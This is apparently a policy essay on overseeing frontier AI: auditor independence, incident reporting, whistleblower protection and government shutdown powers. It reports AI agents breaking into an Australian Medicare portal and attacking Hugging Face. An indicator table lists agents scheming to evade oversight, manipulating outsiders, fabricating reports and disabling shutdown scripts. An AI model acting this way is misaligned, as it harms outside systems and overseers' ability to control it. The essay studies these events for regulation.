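Public officials don't depend on developers for fees, but their governments have their own interests in AI. CNBC reports that Donald Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and doesn't want to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. Staff at the American testing centre would know that the president might not welcome a harsh verdict on an American company.

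The centre also has more freedom to criticise foreign models. It needs American developers' cooperation to test their unreleased models, but anyone can download the DeepSeek models it evaluated in 2025. It could reassure people that it is impartial by running the same tests on American models and publishing the results side by side.

A government may also want to find danger because danger justifies giving it more power. Governor Newsom published California's proposals for shutdown powers in the same week that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president according to CalMatters, promoted the proposals on a visit to Washington. None of this is improper, but a state employee who assessed OpenAI that week would have known that a favourable finding could help the company in court.

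The report also suggests funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. The state would then earn more when auditors did more work. California could avoid this small conflict of interest by funding CalCompute some other way.

All of this is evidence of motive. There is no known case of a government changing a finding about a frontier model to protect a company or to gain power over one. However, officials could quietly influence a finding by choosing what to test, and the public might never know.

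### A randomised experiment on pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit, and they hired and paid private firms to do it. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

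The old system already had safeguards like the ones now proposed for AI. The regulator certified audit teams and could withdraw the certificate of anyone who filed false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

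The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

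Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a pollution reading was within the legal limit. The new system reduced such false reports by 80%. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more honestly under the new one. This is perhaps the most useful result for a regulator, because it shows that the main problem was not a few dishonest firms, so licensing alone would not have solved it.

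Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. These plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly too high. Honest audits would probably have changed much less if the regulator had not punished the worst offenders.

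The experiment strongly supports breaking the financial link between developers and assessors, but it has limits as a guide to AI. The researchers tested the four parts together, so the results don't show how well assignment or pooled fees would work alone. They also followed the plants for only two years, and they warn that the engineers who repeated the readings might eventually start to collude with the auditors.

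The biggest difference is that pollution is easy to measure. A second engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. The auditors in Gujarat either knew the truth or could have found it out for the price of a laboratory test, and the new system paid them to report it. An AI assessor may not know whether a model is dangerous, and a bonus for accuracy can't help if nobody can tell which assessments were accurate.

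### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. A bank that expected a poor rating could go to another agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received its top rating in 2006.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that commercial pressure was part of the cause. In one study, of a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged mortgage-related products more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. The other study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

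This example carries over to AI quite well. Both markets have a few large clients, a few assessors and a complicated new product with a short history. But payment doesn't explain all of the failure. The agencies also believed that house prices were unlikely to fall nationwide, and an agency that charged investors could have made the same mistake. AI assessors may likewise share a wrong assumption, regardless of who pays them. The agencies' mistakes became obvious within a few years, when borrowers stopped paying. A mistaken verdict on an AI model might go unnoticed for longer or become obvious only in a disaster.

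The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a company's own employees do the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software, acting on a faulty reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. A House of Representatives committee investigating the crashes obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees with these delegated duties said they had perceived undue pressure.

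Delegation wasn't the only fault, because Boeing employees also deceived the FAA about the software, as the company admitted in a 2021 settlement. An outside assessor could have been deceived too. American airlines also had an excellent safety record through many years of delegation, so the crashes don't show that delegation always fails. The case is most relevant to developers' internal auditors, including the teams that companies promised under the White House Accord, and less relevant to METR or Apollo Research, whose staff don't work for the developer. It should still worry governments that plan to rely on outside assessors, because officials who delegate the technical work may lose the ability to check it.

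### Shopping for a verdict

A developer that can choose among assessors doesn't need to corrupt any of them. Suppose that four honest assessors examine a dangerous model, and that each would independently flag the danger with probability 0.7. A regulator that picked one at random would get a warning 70% of the time. A developer that could see all four verdicts and publish only the kindest would escape a flag unless all four assessors raised one:

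P(escape) = 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76

The developer's chance of escaping rises from 30% to about 76%, although every assessor did honest work.

If the regulator sees all four verdicts, it can turn the disagreement to its advantage. Suppose also that each assessor would wrongly flag a safe model 10% of the time. The result then depends mostly on the rule for combining the verdicts:

| Rule | Dangerous model flagged | Safe model wrongly flagged |
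|---|---|---|
| One assessor, drawn at random | 70% | 10% |
| Developer publishes the kindest of four | 24% | 0.01% |
| Regulator acts if any of the four flags | 99% | 34% |
| Regulator acts if at least two of the four flag | 92% | 5% |

In both columns, requiring two flags is better than relying on one assessor. It also removes much of a developer's reason to shop for a lenient assessor, because the regulator still reads the other three reports.

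A developer rarely needs to commission four reports, because it can hire the assessor with the most lenient reputation, or ask several how they would run the test and choose the method it likes best. This gives assessors who want work a reason to become lenient. Regulators could prevent some of this by making developers register every assessment before it starts, including ones they later cancel.

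The calculation assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent. In such a small field they often won't be, so a developer would gain less from shopping around, and using four assessors would help less, than the table suggests.

### Assignment and pooled fees

California's November report recommends considering a system in which state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hire their own. This would stop developers from choosing lenient auditors, but a governor who wanted a harsh verdict could choose the harshest one. Drawing lots among qualified auditors would prevent both problems, as it did in Gujarat.

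The lottery would need enough qualified people for each kind of audit, since a model tester can't simply take over an audit of computer security. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms for a few hundred plants. The assignments should also last longer than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest this for complicated work in which an auditor first has to learn about the client, which surely includes auditing frontier AI.

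Compulsory assignment could make developers less helpful. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations often do the minimum when they need an assessment only to comply with the law. Assessors then struggle to persuade them to make deeper changes. This is a real drawback, but the rule is meant for developers that cooperate only with assessors they chose.

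Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's fee from depending on its verdict. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The fund need not cost much. Placing 25 assessors at each of five developers, at $400,000 per assessor, would cost $50 million a year. A levy of 0.05% would cover that if the five developers had combined revenue of $100 billion.

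A pool needs independent managers, because developers that controlled it together could cut off funding to an assessor who criticized them as easily as one developer could. It must also pay for computing. If an investigator still depends on free credits from the company under investigation, as METR did in the Hugging Face case, the pool has removed only part of the dependence. The evaluators who spoke to Bauer-Kahan were afraid of losing access to developers' systems, and a pool can't provide that access.

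Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. This could work well for contained incidents but not for the worst cases, which no insurer could pay for. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model yet, since there is little evidence on the alternatives, but they want the industry to make progress towards one by the end of 2026.

### Second teams and published dissent

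Repeat checks discourage dishonest work even when they cover only a small sample. If an assessor slanted ten findings and a second team had a 20% chance of rechecking each one, the team would have about an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of them. The second team could reread a random sample of transcripts, rerun some tests on the same checkpoint, or reinterview a few employees without repeating the whole assessment.

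In Gujarat, the second reading came soon after the first, when the plant was much the same. An AI developer might change its model and monitoring before a second team arrives, so the law should require it to preserve the versions that the first team examined. Even then, the two teams' results may differ by chance, because a model can behave differently each time it runs. A second team can therefore prove that the first team left out a transcript much more easily than it can prove that the first team misjudged a risk.

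Assessors who disagree should publish their reasons, as dissenting judges do. A single agreed report tends to use language everyone can accept, so readers never learn that one assessor was alarmed. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. But a developer, or a government that doesn't want to act, can then quote whichever opinion it prefers. A rule fixed in advance, such as the two-flag rule, would leave them less choice.

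### Distance between assessors and developers

Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight from a developer to its assessor, or the reverse. They address bias from loyalty to a former employer or the hope of a future job. California's new law does little about the hope of a future job, because its ban on job-seeking ends with the audit.

Long cooling-off periods would exclude some of the people who know most. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a recent employee can't lead an audit but can work on a narrow technical part of it as a subcontractor. They would also forbid lead auditors to hold shares in the company they audit, and make everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. Many experts hold shares in private AI companies and can't easily sell them, so a ban for everyone would exclude even more people.

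These rules can distance someone from an employer but not from the profession. Someone who leaves OpenAI and waits two years will still have learned the work there. A regulator can compensate a little by adding people from other fields, such as accident investigators and bank examiners. They will need help with the technology, but they are more likely to question what people in AI take for granted.

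### Forecasts before testing

Assessors can record their expectations before they see any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measurements and criteria for success in advance, as scientists often do for experiments. They point out that the standard for passing an AI evaluation is often implicit. An assessor who sets the standard after seeing the results can choose it to fit the model's score.

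A regulator could go further and ask for probabilities. Before testing, each assessor would write down how likely they think the danger is and how much each possible result would change that estimate. This would separate their earlier beliefs from their reading of the evidence, though it wouldn't remove those beliefs. In the example above, one assessor moved from 1% to 5% and the other from 50% to 83%, so the regulator could see that they agreed about how strongly the test result pointed to danger.

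Regulators could also keep score on events that happen often enough to count, such as whether agents at a given developer will escape a test environment in the next six months. The Brier score is a common measure:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by squaring the difference between the probability the assessor gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an escape happened, an assessor who had forecast 80% would score 0.04 and one who had forecast 20% would score 0.64. One forecast is little evidence of an assessor's judgement, but after 50 a regulator would know whose judgement to trust about escapes.

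Assessors who forecast small failures well may still forecast catastrophes badly. They may also learn to register safe, vague predictions, and a strict plan could discourage them from following up on something unexpected. They should be free to depart from the plan as long as they report where they did.

### Review by a court

If a regulator acts on a biased verdict, the developer can ask a court to overturn the decision. Judges don't depend on developers or evaluators for work, and they can make officials disclose their reasons. Court review is probably the best protection against a government that uses safety as an excuse to punish a company.

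But courts mostly correct bias against developers. A developer can sue over a verdict that is too harsh, while the people who would be harmed by one that is too lenient may not know it exists. American courts also generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. If officials fear being overruled only for harshness, judicial review may make them more lenient.

Judges will rarely know enough to decide whether a model is dangerous, but they can check whether the regulator followed its procedure, considered the important evidence and explained its conclusion. It would be easier for a regulator to show that it had done so if it had registered its tests in advance and published any dissent.

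### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is an association that METR, Transluce and other evaluation groups founded in December 2025. On 18 September 2026, after several developers had promised to embed evaluators, it published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask for at least five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
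2. Developers should embed several organisations with different views and expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak directly to the board, and developers should redact only critical secrets, within a time limit.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such results.
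5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, including candid private conversations with staff, except where customers' or other outsiders' data needs protection.

The signatories agree on how to examine AI, even though they hold very different views about its danger. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks extinction is a serious possibility, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that people should treat AI as a normal technology. However, many signatories work for evaluators and would get more work if developers accepted the conditions.

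Giving the assessor full editorial control is one of the most valuable conditions. Without it, a developer can remove an important finding and leave a report that reads as an endorsement. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but would put its objections on the record so readers could see what it tried to change. OpenAI's redaction terms for its November assessments are narrower than a veto but still affect what the public can learn. Even with full editorial control, an assessor may choose to leave something out, and no contract can prevent that.

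The conditions have already proved hard to insist on. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter along with two colleagues. Two months later, Transluce accepted much less access from OpenAI than the letter asks for. Transluce was open about the terms, and some access may well be better than none. But if an organisation whose leaders signed the letter can't hold out for the minimum, other evaluators probably can't either. The signatories say somebody should standardise and enforce conditions like these.

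The letter asks developers to rely on independent evaluators but still lets them choose which ones, so a developer could meet all five conditions and pick the most lenient organisations. It also has no explicit rule on cooling-off periods and doesn't address the state's interests. A regulator could start with the five conditions and add a requirement that evaluators be assigned by lot.

### What no payment rule removes

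Changing who pays assessors can make them report what they know, but it won't help them notice what everyone in their field overlooks, and it has little effect on their existing beliefs. The rating agencies' confidence in house prices and an evaluator's fear of superintelligence are both sincere, so their answers would be the same whoever paid them. Public funding may even increase the government's influence over the verdict.

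Inspectors would also still need access after a change in how they were paid, but a law could remove the developer's right to refuse it. The state's interest is harder to deal with because the state writes the law. Fixed terms for the head of the inspectorate would help, as would a duty to send findings to the legislature as well as to ministers. An allied government's institute could also repeat the most important tests, since it would be less interested in protecting an American company or winning an American election.

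The best remedy for bias from earlier beliefs is probably to appoint people who disagree. A regulator could put a sceptic and a pessimist on the same team and have them agree on the tests, and on what each result would mean, before either sees the data. If their estimates are still far apart at the end, the regulator should publish both probabilities and let elected officials decide which mistake they would rather risk, because that is no longer a technical question.

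## Learning of failures between examinations

An assessor's verdict on a developer applies only to the time of the examination. Between examinations, a regulator learns of failures only if somebody reports them. The report could come from the developer, an outsider whose systems a model has damaged, or an employee who thinks the company is hiding something. In 2026 the Australian government waited nearly three months for such a report.

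### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, using an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which describes those messages. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

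| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived. | 84 |
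| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability. | 88 |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. | 92 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. | 109 |

The Latvian news site Jauns.lv reports in *Kurš kuru kontrolē* that 84 days passed between the breach and the email. It used the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email; using either country's dates for both gives 83 days. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for most of that time, but it then knew for at least 29 days without telling Australia.

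Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the start of his evidence to the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the agent had accessed no personal health records. When a member of the inquiry asked why nobody had contacted ministers, Kwon said staff were "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he conceded this was "not good enough".

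That explains why the email went to a technical inbox, but not why it took a month to send. Kwon came closer to explaining the delay when he said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately in future, and said it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. OpenAI had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, which he said had allowed it to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Kwon supported mandatory reporting because it would set "clear expectations".

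### When each deadline would have expired

Reporting deadlines differ in length and in when they start. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred", according to the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. California's November report would cut the state's 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. In Europe, the Code of Practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is five days from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement.

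If each clock had started on 12 August, the deadlines would have been these:

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 13 August | no, nobody was in such danger |
| California's proposal | 48 hours | 14 August | depends on how widely legislators define an incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | no, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its definitions closely follow California's |
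| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | doubtful, because the model was unreleased and the damage slight |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | 15 days | 27 August | probably not, because the breach injured nobody |

OpenAI's email came two weeks after the latest of these deadlines, but probably none of the rules required it to report at all. California has also interpreted its law narrowly, saying that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

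A report to California might not have helped Australia anyway. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers normally report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the law has no provision for telling the victim or a foreign government. A reporting law should therefore require the developer to notify the victim as well as the regulator.

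Shorter deadlines also don't reduce the time a company takes to notice a breach, which in this case was 54 of the 83 days. They may even give developers slightly more reason not to search their records, since developers can only report what they discover. As a partial remedy, OpenAI wants California to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The law could also count the deadline from when the developer should reasonably have noticed the breach.

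New York's wording could also let a developer delay its report by investigating for weeks before it "determines" that anything happened. It would be better to count the reporting deadline from the first reasonable suspicion and let the developer correct its report later. SB 53 already allows amended reports.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the yearly revenue above which a developer counts as "large". New York can charge up to $3 million for violations after the first. California's law, SB 53, also requires smaller frontier developers to report, but only large ones can be fined under it.

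### Which near misses should count

A near miss is an event that does little damage but could have done much more in slightly different circumstances. The Medicare breach is a good example. It happened about three weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and in both cases an agent without the usual safeguards attacked an outsider to get information for a task. If OpenAI had noticed and reported the first breach, a regulator could have asked what other agents were doing while there was still time to prevent the second.

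The original RAISE Act might have covered such events. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Act counted anything that created a "demonstrable increased risk" of critical harm as a safety incident, but the amendments replaced this wording.

A much lower threshold could produce more reports than the office receiving them can read. Suppose that one agent run in 10,000 produces something reportable. A developer that starts 30,000 runs a day would then send about 1,100 reports a year. If each report took one person two days, an office of ten people could handle about 1,100 in a year of 220 working days, so a single developer would occupy the whole office. With five such developers, four reports in five would go unread, possibly including the serious ones.

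The regulator can avoid this by asking for immediate reports of dangerous events and a regular summary of the rest. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, gives a useful list of what to look for. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, in which an "indicator" is a behaviour that would suggest a loss of control and an "indication" is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. The table gives the paper's seven indicators, with examples and a suggested timetable for reporting events outside a sealed test.

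| Indicator | Example | When to report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | an agent appears to follow instructions while secretly evading oversight | immediately |
| Manipulation | an agent invents people to press an outsider into approving its code | immediately |
| Deception | an agent fabricates data in a report to its operator | in a summary, unless it was hiding a breach |
| Self-preserving behaviour | an agent disables a script meant to shut it down | immediately |
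| Unauthorised resource acquisition | an agent breaks into the Medicare portal | immediately |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that worked in training but does harm elsewhere) | an agent completes programs but keeps leaving security holes | in a summary, unless the harm is serious |
| Model and behaviour drift | a model slowly loses its safe behaviour over months of use | in a summary, unless it happens suddenly |

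Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors say that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or commercial use. A law that required developers to report every indication immediately would therefore produce far too many reports. Some indicators are also hard to establish, since people can argue for months about whether an agent was scheming. Reporting duties should depend on events a developer can see in its records, such as an agent entering a system without permission or switching off a monitor.

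The paper also has a scale of warning levels, from 0 (no indicators observed) to 5 (control has failed, corrections don't work and the harm is widespread). At Level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in production, meaning ordinary use. This distinction works poorly for the Medicare breach, which began in an evaluation but reached a real government server, so someone could in good faith put it at Level 1. A regulator using the scale should classify an incident by the systems the agent reached, whatever the developer was doing when it started the agent.

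The summaries need checking, because the developer decides which events are minor. Inspectors could compare a random sample of the developer's internal alerts with what it reported. A law can also let other people report. California and New York both accept reports from the public, according to SB 53 and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, so a victim can report an incident without waiting for the developer to do so. California must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's.

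### What a useful report contains

SB 53 requires only four things in an incident report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A regulator could open a file with this information but would need more to decide whether anyone is still in danger.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia was better in some respects. It described how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, which data the model had read, and a small test file the model had created. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to the address where members of the public report insecure websites. The agency spent the following days checking that the vulnerability was real. If the first sentence had said that OpenAI's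 own agent had broken in, the news might have reached a minister much sooner.

The first report should cover what officials need in the next few hours:

- which model was involved, what its task was and which safeguards were off
- whether it or any copies are still running, and who can stop them
- what it read, changed, copied or left behind, and whose systems it reached
- when the event began, when the company noticed, and how
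- what the company still doesn't know, and which records it has preserved

The developer can wait until the amended report to explain why the model behaved as it did. It should send the first report to a contact who is on duty at all hours, because a 48-hour deadline achieves little if nobody reads the report for another 36 hours.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

If a developer conceals an incident, a regulator may hear of it only from an employee.

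SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, for reporting a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding anyone accused in a report.

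The rules of evidence favour the employee. An employee who sues must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order a temporary remedy while the case continues and must consider whether other employees would otherwise be afraid to speak.

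These protections are strong, but they cover only certain employees and certain reports. A programmer outside the safety team who came across the Medicare breach might not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a violation, but a breach that nobody had to report may not be a violation. Even a safety researcher would have to connect the breach to a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, unless the company had broken the safety rules in some other way. A wider definition of a reportable incident would therefore also protect more employees.

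According to CalMatters, the November report also recommends extending protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors may test models or investigate alarms, and a company can end a contract more easily than it can fire an employee. Many people speak candidly only after they have left a company, but former employees may still fear being sued or losing their shares.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

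OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected the three safety researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with that person. A week later, OpenAI called them to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

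OpenAI says that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It denied firing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns.

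The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. In their letter, the researchers say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

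The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The disappearing messages could have hidden a leak, or the researchers might have wanted privacy. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and Anthropic keeps its own from METR too. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three disclosed, and they say it never told them in writing either. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether the punishment was proportionate.

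SB 53 would treat the two explanations differently. A researcher fired for telling METR something confidential would probably have no claim, because METR is not among the recipients the law lists. The law protects warnings to a manager if they meet its test of danger. If the researchers could show that such warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

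A government that relies on outside assessors should let developers' employees speak to them without risking their jobs. The law could protect disclosures to licensed assessors, with a narrow exception for secrets such as model architectures, which employees could still disclose to a cleared official. It could also require a developer to give written reasons before dismissing anyone for talking to an assessor, and to send the regulator a copy.

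## Ordering a developer to slow, stop or shut down

A regulator that learns of a dangerous failure could order the developer to repair the model while it keeps running, or to switch it off. Few governments have clear powers to do either. The harshest order the United States has given a frontier developer relied on export law.

### From a repair to a shutdown

The table lists six possible orders, roughly from mild to severe, and covers the United States and the European Union.

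| Order | Who can give it today | Who has proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a fault | European Commission | California's November report |
| Publish a finding | nobody in general, though institutes and evaluators can publish what their agreements allow | AI Evaluator Forum, for embedded evaluators |
| Delay a release | European Commission, within the EU; US Commerce Department in some cases, through export controls | Amodei |
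| Restrict internal deployment | nobody clearly | Amodei; California's report, for AI that designs AI |
| Pause training | nobody clearly | Amodei; Sanders and Casar, for all advanced development |
| Shut a model down | European Commission, by withdrawing it from the EU market; US Commerce Department in some cases, through export controls | California's report and several bills in Congress |

The largest gap is in the rows on internal deployment and training. Only these two kinds of order would have applied to the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

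### Fines and lawsuits

The European Commission has the widest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can ask a developer to meet its duties under the Act, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, breaks the rules, supplies false information or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice.

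No fine or forced withdrawal under these powers was publicly known by early December. The powers were only four months old, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion under EU law, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage called California's penalties relatively weak even compared with the EU's. But a developer might pay even the EU fine if the model earned it much more, so the power to take a model off the market is probably more useful.

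In a November lawsuit, California Attorney General Rob Bonta is also seeking to hold OpenAI liable for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. If he wins, other developers will have a reason to contain their agents better. But a lawsuit is a poor way to stop a model that is dangerous today, because it can take years, and this one concerns attacks that have already happened.

### The order against Fable 5

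On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 after 19 days.

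The order shows that a government can get a model switched off within hours, but outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified because officials disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic said that other models already on the market could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. Anthropic and the government then settled the matter privately. According to the Commerce Secretary, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council objects that other developers still don't know what would lead to a similar order against them.

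Export controls are also a poor tool for preventing loss of control, because they restrict who gets access to a model. If Anthropic could have separated its users by nationality, its American staff could have kept using Fable 5 for anything, including training its successor. Representative Lori Trahan had already complained that "no federal agency has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. The Fable 5 order is consistent with her complaint, since the Commerce Department had to stretch a power meant for something else.

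Several bills would give a federal agency clearer authority. The FRONTIER Act includes a power to suspend models. Another bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Varona (2026), in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That power seems very broad, since a model can be capable of great harm and still behave well. In November, three House members outlined a narrower power in the SAFE AI Act, which would cover models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that this wording doesn't specify what evidence officials would need.

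### California's proposed emergency shutdown

California's November report describes an emergency power in more detail. Officials could order a developer to halt a model that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of human control. The developer would have the first duty to contain the problem, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused to act.

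UA.News describes the required evidence as "compelling". The exact word will matter if legislators adopt the plan, because a standard such as "credible" would let officials act on much weaker evidence. Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they couldn't switch off the whole model if cutting an agent's internet access were enough.

The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it, although the developer could ask the judge for a temporary injunction. If the order was a mistake, the developer would bear the harm at first. That seems right for a threat that could become irreversible within days, as long as the court acts quickly. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update the state's safety guidance.

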